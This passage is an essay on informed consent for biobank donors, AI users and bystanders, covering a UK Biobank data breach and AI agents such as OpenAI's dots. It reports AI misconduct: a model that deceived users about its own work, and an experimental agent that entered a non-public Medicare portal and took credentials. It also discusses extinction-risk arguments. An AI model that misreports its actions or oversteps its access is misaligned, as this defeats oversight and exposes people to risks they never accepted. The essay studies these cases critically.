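The next dispute began in October 2024, when the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics, an American company, was offering to help couples choose among their embryos by predicted IQ, which British clinics may not do. The company had used UK Biobank data to develop its genetic predictions. According to the Guardian, it referred to predicting complex traits in its application for the data but did not mention embryos or IQ. UK Biobank replied that Heliospect had used the data only for the approved purpose of generating risk scores for particular conditions. It added that exploring the use of those scores to screen embryos was consistent with its rules.

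If so, the rules have a large gap. Risk scores for disease are clearly health-related research, and UK Biobank could hardly have refused a project on them. But a company that learns to predict one trait from a genome has learned much of what it needs to predict another, and it can use that skill for customers who have no contact with UK Biobank. A donor who thinks it wrong to select embryos has still contributed to the practice. She could have withdrawn afterwards, but that would not have undone the company's work.

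### The 2026 breach

By early 2026 UK Biobank was also facing criticism of its security. *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)*, by the campaign group medConfidential, cites a Guardian report that researchers had repeatedly published participants' hospital data online. Rocher and Morley (2026) counted this as the latest in a series of scandals in their BMJ editorial, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. They wrote that in 2024 a group promoting racist pseudoscience had claimed on film to have UK Biobank data, and that in 2025 intelligence officials had expressed concern that one in five successful applications came from China. On 14 April 2026, the date of the editorial, someone emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was on sale.

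The fullest account of what followed is an oversight committee's report, which UK Biobank (2026) published in June. An unnamed researcher, presumably in China, had sent the email about Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download, but three appeared to offer the records of individual participants, and one of those advertised records on all 500,000 participants.

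UK Biobank traced the data to hospitals in China with approved projects. At one, a postgraduate who was not on the project had used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The source of the third listing was still partly unexplained when the committee reported.

Since 2024 nearly all researchers have had to analyse the data on UK Biobank's own online platform, which stopped them downloading the original files but let them download their results. No one checked whether these results contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people involved modified the records and then exported them. It knew about this weakness and was already buying an automated system to check files, due in 2027. It had estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

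Older copies of the data were also outside UK Biobank's control. Between 2012 and 2024, it let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download data to their own computers, on condition that they deleted it when they finished. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting it.

UK Biobank apologised for being too slow to police researchers, but argues that the danger to donors was small. The data contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers, Alibaba removed the listings quickly, and UK Biobank believes that no one bought the data. It also says that in 14 years it has not learned of anyone identifying a participant without the participant's cooperation.

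This is only partly reassuring. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* reports that the minister responsible told Parliament the data could include gender, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits. Rocher and Morley argue that people in such datasets are often vulnerable to re-identification. The oversight committee, whose members all came from UK Biobank's existing committees, found a lack of hard evidence on the question and recommended research that takes new AI models into account. It also acknowledged that UK Biobank could not verify much of what the hospitals had said. UK Biobank knows of no re-identification, but that is weak evidence that none has happened, because its own monitoring had missed the listings.

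Many donors learned of the breach from the news. UK Biobank posted a statement on its website on 23 April, the day the minister addressed Parliament, but it began emailing donors only on 28 April and posting letters on 1 May. It had no valid contact details for about 9,000 of them. The committee found that the delay in contacting donors annoyed them most.

Even so, by 22 May only 158 of the roughly 425,000 donors UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw. The reports about insurers had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China to 166. Most donors may well have heard the news and decided that the research was still worth it, as the focus groups would suggest. But withdrawal figures are a poor measure of approval, because leaving does not retrieve a copy someone has already taken, so a donor who is angry about a breach gains little by it.

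UK Biobank banned the hospitals it held responsible and closed the platform to everyone until it could check what researchers took out. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) that access would return in phases from September, and researchers were still asking in mid-September when they could get back in. In November the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen in phases, with stricter vetting of researchers and their institutions, more active monitoring and tougher penalties.

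### New inferences from old samples

Even if a biobank keeps its data perfectly secure, it could come to hold information that its donors did not knowingly give. A stored genome does not change, but people can infer more from it as reference databases grow and AI models improve. Nogel uses the term "sample–data–inference gap" for the difference between what a donor hands over and what researchers later infer from it.

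Her example is Hungary, which changed its law in 2025 to allow broad consent for medical research of "national strategic significance". Before donors sign, researchers must tell them that they will never receive any results. The rules also forbid re-identifying a coded sample to benefit the donor or a close relative. Suppose a woman gives blood under this law, and ten years later a new model flags one of her genetic variants as a likely cause of a preventable cancer. Even if other laboratories confirm the finding, the research rules provide no way to warn her.

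She did agree not to be told about any findings, and Nogel accepts that a donor can validly make that choice if someone has explained what it is likely to involve. But when she signed, nobody knew what the research would find. Nogel also cites a large German study in which patients who understood broad consent better were more willing to take part, but more strongly opposed to a strict rule against reporting findings. Many supported the research despite that rule, so their signatures did not show that they agreed with the rule.

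Nogel proposes that the consent form name the uses of AI that the biobank can reasonably foresee, such as training models and repeatedly reanalysing genomes. Researchers would not ask donors about every new analysis, but a major change, such as using a research model in clinical care, would trigger a fresh review and sometimes a new choice for donors. Researchers would also not send donors a model's raw output. If a finding was serious, confirmed and treatable, an independent team could pass it on through the donor's doctor, provided the donor had said she wanted to know.

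This would work well for good news and useful warnings, but less well for inferences that donors would rather nobody made, such as the IQ predictions that Heliospect was selling. AI also makes it harder to separate using data from releasing it. UK Biobank's committee sees a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. If so, a researcher could take the records off a secure platform by exporting the model, without exporting any of the original files.

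### Three kinds of failure

Researchers used the Havasupai tribe's samples outside the purpose they had explained. An independent reviewer who knew what the tribe had heard, not just the wording of the consent form, could have stopped them. This is the easiest failure to prevent because the limit already exists and someone only has to enforce it.

Heliospect's work fell within the stated purpose, at least as UK Biobank understood it, but still conflicted with what some donors believe. Enforcing that purpose more carefully would not have helped those donors. UK Biobank would have had to foresee the objection and exclude embryo selection in advance, or ask donors when the question arose. The insurance dispute is harder to classify. UK Biobank upset people, but whether it also went outside its purpose depends on whether one treats the website's early promise as binding or goes by the enrolment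 documents.

The breach was a failure of oversight and security. No one had approved the sale of the data, which broke contracts the hospitals had signed. The form of consent made no difference, since a donor who had agreed separately to each hospital's project would have had her records exported in the same way. In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue, 2026), Yusuke Inoue argues that biobanks have relied too much on vetting researchers before granting access, and must also track what happens to the data afterwards. One expert likewise told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that the old system of downloads was a vulnerability "built on trust".

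This failure does the most to undermine the idea that donors consent to governance. A donor who lets a biobank choose the studies relies on it to know who has her data and what they are doing with it, and for several years UK Biobank could not be sure of either.

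## Whether AI users can give broad consent

People who choose to use an AI system depend on the company behind it much as donors depend on a biobank, and like donors, they have agreed to something. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Outside Europe, individuals accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using the service.

Few people read terms of service. A contract can bind a user who hasn't read it, but her consent is valid only if she knows the central facts, so it matters whether she would have found them in the terms.

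She would have found one of them. OpenAI warns that answers may be wrong and that users must check them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its assistant Claude, add that a false answer can look accurate because it is detailed. These are good warnings, but much of the rest of the terms concerns who pays for losses. As far as the law permits, both companies limit what they owe a user to $100 or her recent payments, whichever is greater. She learns that she would bear the loss, but not what she might lose or how likely that is. Developers put more of this information in system cards, the test reports they publish alongside a model, but OpenAI's Terms of Use don't mention them.

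### The five conditions applied to an assistant

A general-purpose assistant is designed to have no bounded purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish usage policies that look a little like a biobank's list of excluded research, except that they restrict the customer instead of the organization that wrote them. For instance, Anthropic's section on agents forbids people to use Claude to break into computers and networks, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. OpenAI's terms don't limit the abilities it may add to ChatGPT.

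The missing limits matter less if the assistant only answers questions. Unlike a biobank donor, who never picks the studies, a chatbot's user picks every use by typing a question, so she gives something close to specific consent many times a day. She doesn't need the company to rule out tax advice, for example, if she can choose not to ask for it.

This changes when an assistant acts without being asked. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that work through a user's apps and keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that dots find ways to help "before you ask".

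Asking the questions herself also limits the user's risk, because a wrong answer usually harms her only if she believes it and acts on it. The harm can be serious, as when someone stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice, but an adult can understand that danger, and it is much the same from one question to the next. An agent's risks differ from task to task. Rearranging shifts at a volunteer event, one of OpenAI's examples, carries very different risks from paying an invoice. Anthropic applies the same consumer terms to Claude's chat plans and to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which can act on a user's behalf. Those terms make users responsible for all "Actions" and warn that actions may not go as they intended. Individual users also promise to cover Anthropic's losses from claims connected with their use, so an agent's mistake could cost someone far more than her subscription.

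Independent review is mostly missing. OpenAI's terms don't promise users any outside check of new features. ChatGPT Work, another of its agent products, has a safeguard called Auto-Review, in which advanced models check important actions before they run (The Decoder, *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*). This may well prevent accidents, but the company that sells the agent also runs the check. Users are the other reviewers, since OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require people who use dots to set appropriate limits and review what the agents do and write. This is like a biobank asking each donor to serve as its ethics committee. User review works for a chatbot, because the user reads the answer before using it. But if she has to read everything an agent does overnight, she may gain little by delegating the work.

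Users get continuing information, but they have little right to it. OpenAI gives users 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that materially harm them, and other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Anthropic reserves the right to modify its services at any time without notice, and it treats continued use after it posts new terms as agreement to them. In practice, both companies often tell users more than their terms require. Anthropic published a new privacy policy in June 2026, a month before it took effect, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. OpenAI announces new features prominently, although The Decoder found it hard to tell from the announcement of ChatGPT Work what was new.

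In a 2025 agreement with business customers, OpenAI promises to notify them if an update materially reduces what the service can do. Updates that increase what the service can do matter more for consent. *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* (O'Dea, Naz and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger requirements for researchers who collect data from phones and wearable devices to study mental illness. Participants would get a yearly summary of projects, reports of new privacy risks, and a chance to opt out whenever the scope changed.

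A user can stop using an AI at any time, and wrong answers then stop harming her, but she may not be able to take back data she has already shared. Anthropic lets people opt out of having their conversations used for training, except for those that it flags for safety review or that they have sent feedback on. O'Dea and colleagues warn that removing a person's data from a trained model may be difficult. The user also cannot recall emails that an agent has already sent.

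An assistant that only answers questions meets these conditions fairly well, because its user sets the purpose and reviews its answers. She can't do either for an agent that acts on its own while she is asleep.

### Where the first consent stops

Suppose Ana subscribes to ChatGPT Plus in June 2025 and uses it only to ask about recipes, her lease and her tax return. She knows that it makes mistakes, and she checks anything important. Her consent to the risk of those mistakes is valid.

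In July 2025, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that ChatGPT could navigate websites on its own computer. One suggested task was to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported OpenAI's warning at the time that letting AI take actions and use people's data carries inherent risks. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI added dots to Plus subscriptions at no extra cost. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager, and that Plus users in the US can make purchases through ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's terms, Ana accepted the rules for all these features by continuing to ask ChatGPT about recipes.

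Browsing alone does not expose a user to risks beyond those she first agreed to. If the assistant relies on a false web page, the result is still a wrong answer that she can check.

A user's consent to an assistant that answers questions stops covering the risk once the assistant can change something outside the conversation without her approving that action. Before then, its mistakes could cause harm only if she chose to act on them. If it can send messages from her email account, it could accept a rent increase while she is at work, and her scepticism about its answers would not protect her. She could fairly object that she had agreed only to an assistant that answers questions.

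Purchases may fall on the safe side of this line. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, requires the user to review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). That is specific consent, and Ana would give it even for a pair of socks. An email to her landlord might get less scrutiny. But OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and if it drops the approval step for some purchases, those purchases will need a different kind of consent.

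OpenAI could reply that a dot will not read Ana's email unless she sets it up and decides what access and authority it gets. Setting it up is a separate choice, and it can be new, valid consent if she learns during set-up what the agent may do without asking and how such agents have failed. Anyone about to give a dot access to her inbox would want to know that, the day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. She would also want to know that, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), executives assured people that dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned.

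Even carefully chosen permissions go out of date when the model using them changes. By 3 November OpenAI had made another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, available to dots, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026). A user's permission to manage her email would have stayed the same while the model using it changed. Biobanks face a similar problem with stored genomes. A user who connected her email to an agent that could only sort messages did not agree to let a more capable one negotiate with her landlord. OpenAI should therefore ask users for permission again when an agent's abilities grow substantially, even if its access stays the same.

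### Does it matter that nobody can explain the model?

Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives one answer rather than another. Some medical ethicists think that such "black box" systems undermine patients' informed consent. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose judging these systems by the risk of introducing them instead. They imagine a hospital considering Consent-GPT, a language model that would talk with patients in the weeks before surgery as part of the consent process. The hospital first asks whether there is good scientific reason to think the tool can do this job. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal problems in using it, and finally weighs the possible harms against the benefits. It scores each harm like this:

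risk = probability × severity × (1 ÷ confidence)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. A harm with a probability of 1% and a severity of 100 scores 1 if the hospital is fully confident in those figures, but 10 if its confidence is 0.1. A low-risk tool goes into standard use with light monitoring, while a high-risk tool counts as experimental and needs approval from a research ethics committee and much closer human oversight. The last step includes asking whether patients must give informed consent to the tool.

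Allen and colleagues are right that AI's opacity is not the main obstacle to consent. Patients need to know what a treatment may do to them more than they need to know how it works. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors recommend it, and patients can validly agree to take it because they know roughly how effective it is and that an overdose can destroy the liver.

But the hospital can fill in the formula only because Consent-GPT has one job. No one could put a single probability on what a general-purpose agent will get wrong across millions of people's accounts. And nobody can enter a probability or severity for a harm they haven't thought of, however low the hospital sets its confidence. Opacity makes this problem worse. Because engineers don't understand how the model works, a user who has seen its test results on one kind of task has learned little about how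 it will do on others.

### Consent when the developers don't know either

Sunscreen buyers have been in this position too. Many sunscreens contain titanium dioxide particles so small that they can behave differently from the ordinary powder. Toxicologists still disagreed about the dangers of such nanomaterials in 2016, when Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn considered in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* whether consumers and workers could consent to them. Some earlier writers had objected that nobody had genuinely consented to the risks of nano titanium dioxide. One might reply that nobody could have consented, since consent has to be informed and the information did not exist.

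Spruit and colleagues reject that answer. Drugs often turn out to have unexpected side effects after they reach the market, and volunteers in clinical trials face even more uncertainty, yet doctors and researchers still ask patients and volunteers for informed consent. Spruit and colleagues think uncertainty calls for an open dialogue about possible side effects and about how little anyone knows.

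That seems right, but shoppers rarely get a dialogue. Spruit and colleagues argue that consent depends partly on the relationship between the person who creates a risk and the person who bears it: how dependent one is on the other, how close they are personally, and whether they share interests. A shopper never meets the manufacturer, whereas a patient can question her doctor, who is supposed to want what is good for her.

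An AI user never meets the developer either, although she can ask the product questions. If Ana asks an assistant what could go wrong when she connects her bank account, she may get a patient answer that fits her circumstances, which is close to what O'Neill wanted for tissue donors. But the developer also trained the assistant, and GPT-6.1 Astra misled people about its own work.

Limiting what a user can lose is a better remedy, because a person can consent to a known maximum loss without knowing what might cause it. If Ana gives her agent a prepaid card with $50 on it and no other way to pay, she knows the most it can spend, so she doesn't need a list of everything that might go wrong with its shopping. Limiting which accounts the agent can use and whom it can write to helps for the same reason, but nobody can cap the harm to her reputation at a fixed amount.

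### When work, school or the state requires AI

Many people use AI because someone else has decided that they should. According to Digital Matters, dots became available by default on 18 November 2026 in ChatGPT's workspaces for large organisations and for education, unless an administrator opted out. Each member still has to create her own dot, so the pressure to use one comes from an employer who tells staff to do so rather than from the default. Under OpenAI's Service terms, business customers must obtain any consent they need from their staff, whose conversations an administrator may be able to read.

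An employee who would be fired for refusing to use an agent has not chosen freely in the way that Ana has. Her employer might say that she accepted the job and the tools that come with it, just as a driver isn't asked to consent to each new van. The comparison is fair, but the van is acceptable because the employer must maintain the brakes and is answerable if they fail, not because the driver consented. An employer who requires staff to use an agent should likewise set its limits, give them time to check its work and bear the losses. Requiring an employee to tick a consent box does not transfer these responsibilities to her.

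In schools, someone other than the user often gives consent. Under Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, a person with legal authority to bind the school, or authorised by the school, accepts on its behalf. OpenAI lets children use ChatGPT from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, whereas Anthropic requires users of its consumer services to be at least 18. If a teacher sets a fourteen-year-old homework that she can only do with a chatbot, her parents can agree for her, but they aren't really free to refuse when refusing means a lower mark.

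Suppose a city council closes its counter and accepts housing applications only through an AI assistant. The applicant has no decent alternative. A patient with only one drug left to try can still consent in that position, but the doctor did not cause the illness, whereas the council chose to close its counter. The applicant already has a right to have her claim considered, so making this depend on her accepting the assistant is closer to a threat than to an offer. Spruit and colleagues say that reflection cannot make up for an absence of alternatives, so the council should reopen the counter if it wants her consent to be meaningful.

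### How far a user's consent reaches

Adults often accept uncertain risks without being pressured to. They buy the first version of a new gadget, take up skiing, and try supplements with little evidence behind them. If a woman wants an AI agent to run her calendar and accepts that it may sometimes embarrass her, stopping her for her own good would be disrespectful and would deprive her of a lot of useful help.

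Ana also has an advantage over biobank donors, who rarely see what researchers do with their samples. By December 2026 she has used her assistant for a year and a half and caught it in dozens of mistakes. She probably understands its weaknesses better than she would have from a leaflet. She can extend her trust gradually, letting an agent draft messages at first, then send them to friends, and only later to her landlord.

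This case is strong even if she never read the terms of service, because it depends on what she knows and chooses rather than on what she clicked. It justifies consent to an assistant that answers questions, and to an agent that works within limits she has set and understands. It is weaker for rare disasters. Even if an agent completes a hundred similar tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That record gives her little reassurance if she might lose her savings in the next failure.

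A user's consent also covers only the risks to herself. When the technology journalist Casey Newton tried a dot, it declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule. Newton could accept the risk that it would do so tactlessly, but the people at the radio show had not agreed to anything. OpenAI makes users responsible for what their agents do. That may help settle who pays for a harm, but it does not entitle a user to accept the risk for anyone else.

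## People who never agreed to the risk

Unlike biobank donors and AI users, bystanders have had no chance to say no, so a better consent form would not help them. Biobanks affect some bystanders too. A donor's brother shares much of her genome, and the migration research on the Havasupai samples drew conclusions about the whole tribe, including members who had given no blood. But every biobank starts with volunteers, who bear most of its risks, while an AI company can expose millions of people to a risk without any of them having volunteered.

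### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was looking up how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and got into a non-public part of a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), explaining that this happened during internal training and evaluation and that the model had no authority to do it.

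According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the model retrieved internal files, credentials (such as passwords or keys) and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server, but did not access any individual's records. OpenAI had at first told the government that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the government did not believe "at this stage" that the model had accessed personal information. By early October neither OpenAI nor the government had released the logs that would let outsiders check these claims.

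As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He compared it to something behind a low fence, which the agent had climbed without being asked. But a company can impose a risk on people without harming them, and this incident could have turned out worse. OpenAI also says that its agents tried and failed to get past the access controls of another Australian health body.

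Medicare patients could not have objected, because they did not know. OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the government at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Albanese announced the incident two weeks later. The model was still in testing, so even asking the whole public for permission before every release would have been too late.

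The UK Biobank donors whose records went on sale in China were in a better position than Medicare patients, who cannot withdraw from OpenAI's tests. The donors had chosen to join the Biobank and could still leave.

### A taxi driver who asks first

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a passenger in a taxi with her two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of them, so any sane passenger would say no.

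Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who thinks that advanced AI might take control of the world from humans and possibly kill everyone. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. The comparison is imperfect. The driver's passengers know the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. AI might also do far more good, and far more people might die. And unlike the driver, Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

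Häggström thinks that all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. He seems right about the missing estimate and the missing question, but the case is less clear for the stakes, because the benefits grow along with the danger. The jump would save four people five minutes each and cause 0.04 expected deaths. Suppose GPT-5 saved a billion people five minutes each and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which is appalling for a single product but about 1,250 times fewer deaths per minute saved than the jump. If the chance of killing everyone were 1%, GPT-5 would cause eight times as many expected deaths per minute saved as the jump. So the size of the stakes favours restraint only if the probability of disaster is high enough, and nobody knows that probability.

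Häggström doesn't rest his case for asking on sums like these, because philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Humanity survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but a safe outcome doesn't excuse the failure to ask, just as a driver who jumped the bridge without asking his passengers would still owe them an apology after landing safely.

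Asking for consent looks easy in the taxi example because everyone at risk is in the car with the driver. If the car might also land on the ship below, he would have to ask the crew too, and he might not know how many of them there were.

### Three objections to asking everyone

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, argued in 2006 that informed consent does not work for large groups. Engineers, planners and business ethicists had tried to borrow the idea from medicine, and he thought they had failed. He allowed that a company might still seek informed consent from individual customers and employees, but he objected to applying the idea to everyone else.

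One objection is that nobody can say precisely who the affected people are. A surgeon knows who her patient is, but OpenAI could not have listed the people whom its model's search for skin medicine figures might affect. Similarly, a list of everyone at risk from an AI agent that writes hostile blog posts would not have singled out Scott Shambaugh. The objection is strong if "affected" means harmed, because the victims become known only afterwards, but it is weaker if "affected" means exposed to a risk. For example, a model that could help someone start a pandemic exposes everybody to risk, so the affected people are easy to identify.

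But a list of everybody strengthens Hansson's next objection, that it is unrealistic to give a veto to everyone affected by an engineering project. Informed consent gives each person a veto. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the other patients on the ward are in favour.

Unanimous consent is unrealistic in a large group, even for a very popular project. Suppose a project affects *n* people, and each would agree to it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they all agree is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.999, the project is more popular than almost anything in public life. With 100 people, the chance that everyone agrees is about 90%. With 1,000 it is 37%. With 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000, even though only ten people, on average, would object. For even odds of unanimity among eight billion people, the expected number of objectors worldwide would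 have to be below one.

People read the same news and trust the same experts, so their decisions are not independent. This makes unanimity more likely, but it remains improbable. Even if half of the 10,000 were certain to agree, the other 5,000 would all agree only about once in 150 attempts. A veto also tempts people to bargain. Any of the 10,000 could refuse until the developer paid them, even if they did not mind the project at all.

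Hansson's remaining objection, which he considered the most important, is that informed consent only asks people to accept or refuse a proposal someone else has made, when they should be able to take part in the whole decision, including working out the alternatives. The taxi driver, for example, has only asked his passenger about jumping this bridge, when she might want to know whether there is another. Similarly, a company that asked the public "May we release this agent?" would leave out people who want the agent without access to the open internet, or who want it a year later, after more testing.

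This is a good argument for involving people earlier, but it does not show that their consent is unnecessary. A woman who spends months helping to plan a dam above her village may still refuse to live below it. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, distinguishes consent from public participation and notes that people can consent to a project they had no part in developing. People can also help develop a project without consenting to it. Participation gives them influence over the plan, but it doesn't make the result permissible towards those who still object.

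Häggström draws on Hansson to set out a dilemma. If everyone has a veto, the technological progress that has created so much wealth will stop. If not everyone has one, some people will bear risks they never accepted, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical notion of informed consent does not suit decisions that affect a whole society.

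He still thinks AI companies going ahead without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone. Even if their plans succeed, he expects them to wreak havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society. Democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters knew the subject well, and he sees neither. Unlike a patient's consent, collective consent of this kind binds the people who voted against it.

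Three writers on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, changed their minds in a similar way. Wong reports that Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research in 2009, but that by 2013 they had rejected it in favour of decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

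### Should anyone have a veto?

The arithmetic shows that giving everyone a veto would stop nearly everything, which might be the right result for some projects. In the taxi, one refusal is surely enough. If two passengers wanted to jump and the third did not, nobody would think the driver could go ahead just because most of them had agreed. The third passenger might die, and the others would gain only five minutes.

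However, it would be absurd to let people veto small risks. Häggström points out that whenever he crosses a street, there is a tiny chance that he will set off a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo led to the First World War in 1914. Yet nobody needs the world's permission to cross a street. He also wouldn't object to GPT-5 if its chance of ending civilisation were 1 in 10³⁰.

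This suggests that people should have a veto over catastrophic risks but not over trivial ones. But someone has to draw the line, and people disagree enormously about where. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI her "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2%. With eight billion people alive, 2% comes to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson's reason, as Häggström reports it, is that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure for his own parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

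When Aaronson accepts a 2% risk, he can speak only for himself, because a person can waive only her own claims. If each person may veto any risk above her own threshold, the most cautious person on earth decides for everybody. If everyone must share one threshold instead, people cannot choose it unanimously, for the same reason they cannot agree unanimously on a release. So even a veto limited to catastrophic risks depends on first choosing a threshold that some people will reject.

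Someone among eight billion people will always refuse, so giving everyone a veto over a type of AI model amounts to banning it. A ban may well be right if the danger is great enough, but its supporters should argue for it on those grounds. Under a veto, a model that all but one person wanted would be just as unacceptable as one that nearly everyone feared. Häggström's own practical demand is easier to meet than a veto. He would require developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

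### What refusal costs other people

A refusal can hurt people too. Suppose one of the relatives in the taxi is having a heart attack, the hospital is on the far side of the canal, and a five-minute delay would raise his chance of dying by ten percentage points. If the passenger beside him still refuses to let the driver jump, she avoids a 1% risk of her own death, but he bears the added risk from the delay. Either choice exposes someone to a risk they did not agree to.

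If everyone had a veto over AI, a stranger in another country could stop the release of a model that would help find a treatment for a man with a rare disease. Aaronson makes a similar argument for accepting a 2% risk, with the whole human race in the patient's place.

One might reply that the passenger has a claim against the driver not to be thrown off a bridge, while the sick man, who would benefit from the jump, has no claim that others risk their lives to get him to hospital sooner. For the same reason, a doctor may not take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even to save someone's life. If this is right, a bystander's refusal never becomes consent, however much others lose by it. That loss may still give the driver a strong reason to jump, but anyone who thinks he should jump must explain why he may do so without the passenger's permission.

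The strength of the reason depends on what would happen instead. In the original taxi case, refusing causes a five-minute delay because the bridge will come down again. Likewise, the loss from refusing an AI release is the difference between having the model now and having a safer one later, or a more limited one. If a model that designs drugs can run without access to the open internet, the man with the rare disease loses nothing when people object only to that access. Developers who appeal to the benefits of a release ought to show that they could not provide most of those benefits in a less dangerous way.

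### People who do not exist yet

An AI release affects some people who have not been born yet. Wong points out that geoengineering would change the climate for later generations, so requiring everyone's explicit consent would mean getting it from people who don't exist. The effects of some AI decisions last just as long. Someone born in 2040 may have to live with what others do with model weights that a developer published in 2026.

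Parents' consent for young children is of limited use as a model for consent on behalf of future people. A mother can speak for her daughter because she knows and cares about her, and the daughter can reverse many of her mother's decisions when she grows up. Nobody knows the people of 2100 in that way, and their ancestors will already have made many of the decisions that matter to them.

Some philosophers count all the people who would never be born as part of the loss from extinction. Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ more people might live on Earth, which would raise the expected toll of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from 8,000 lives to ten billion. Häggström has some sympathy with this view but considers it an impractical detour, since AI might kill people who are alive now. The view also fits poorly with consent. The absence of people who never exist may be a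 loss, but they have no claims to waive and nobody has failed to ask them.

Requiring the consent of people who will exist in the future before imposing a lasting risk on them would rule out dams, nuclear waste stores and most new cities. It would also be impossible to obey. A generation that gave up AI altogether would deprive its descendants of whatever AI might have done for them, and they would not have agreed to that either. Consent therefore cannot be the test for decisions of this kind. People alive now still owe their successors a justification for what they do, but it has to be one that does not depend on a response.

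### Consent by conduct

Even if nobody has asked living people for their consent, one might infer it from what they do. Wong distinguishes three models of consent. In explicit consent, people agree to a decision. In implied consent, someone infers their agreement from what they did, or failed to do, in a sufficiently similar situation. Hypothetical consent requires only that they would agree under suitable conditions, so it is a way to justify a decision without their agreement.

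Wong thinks writers on geoengineering have been too quick to assume that consent must be explicit. Some of them object that releasing sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere would be undemocratic, because people could neither opt out nor directly decide its course. Wong replies that people might still be able to give another kind of consent. In his view, which kind a person prefers depends on her ideal of politics. For example, people who want citizens to take part directly in decisions will tend to ask for explicit consent, while people who favour representative democracy may accept less.

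Wong is right that the critics need to give an argument. But he mainly asks what makes a decision politically legitimate, and he explicitly sets aside the question of what could justify exposing a particular person to a risk. The case of bystanders raises that second question. If a Medicare patient has a claim against OpenAI, she can waive it only through her own actions, so a better theory of democracy would not remove it.

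One argument for implied consent is that people who drive cars and fly in aeroplanes may have implicitly accepted any technology that is no more dangerous. The American engineer Chauncey Starr made comparisons of this sort in 1969, but he estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. A woman who goes climbing every weekend has not agreed to let a factory expose her to the same chance of death.

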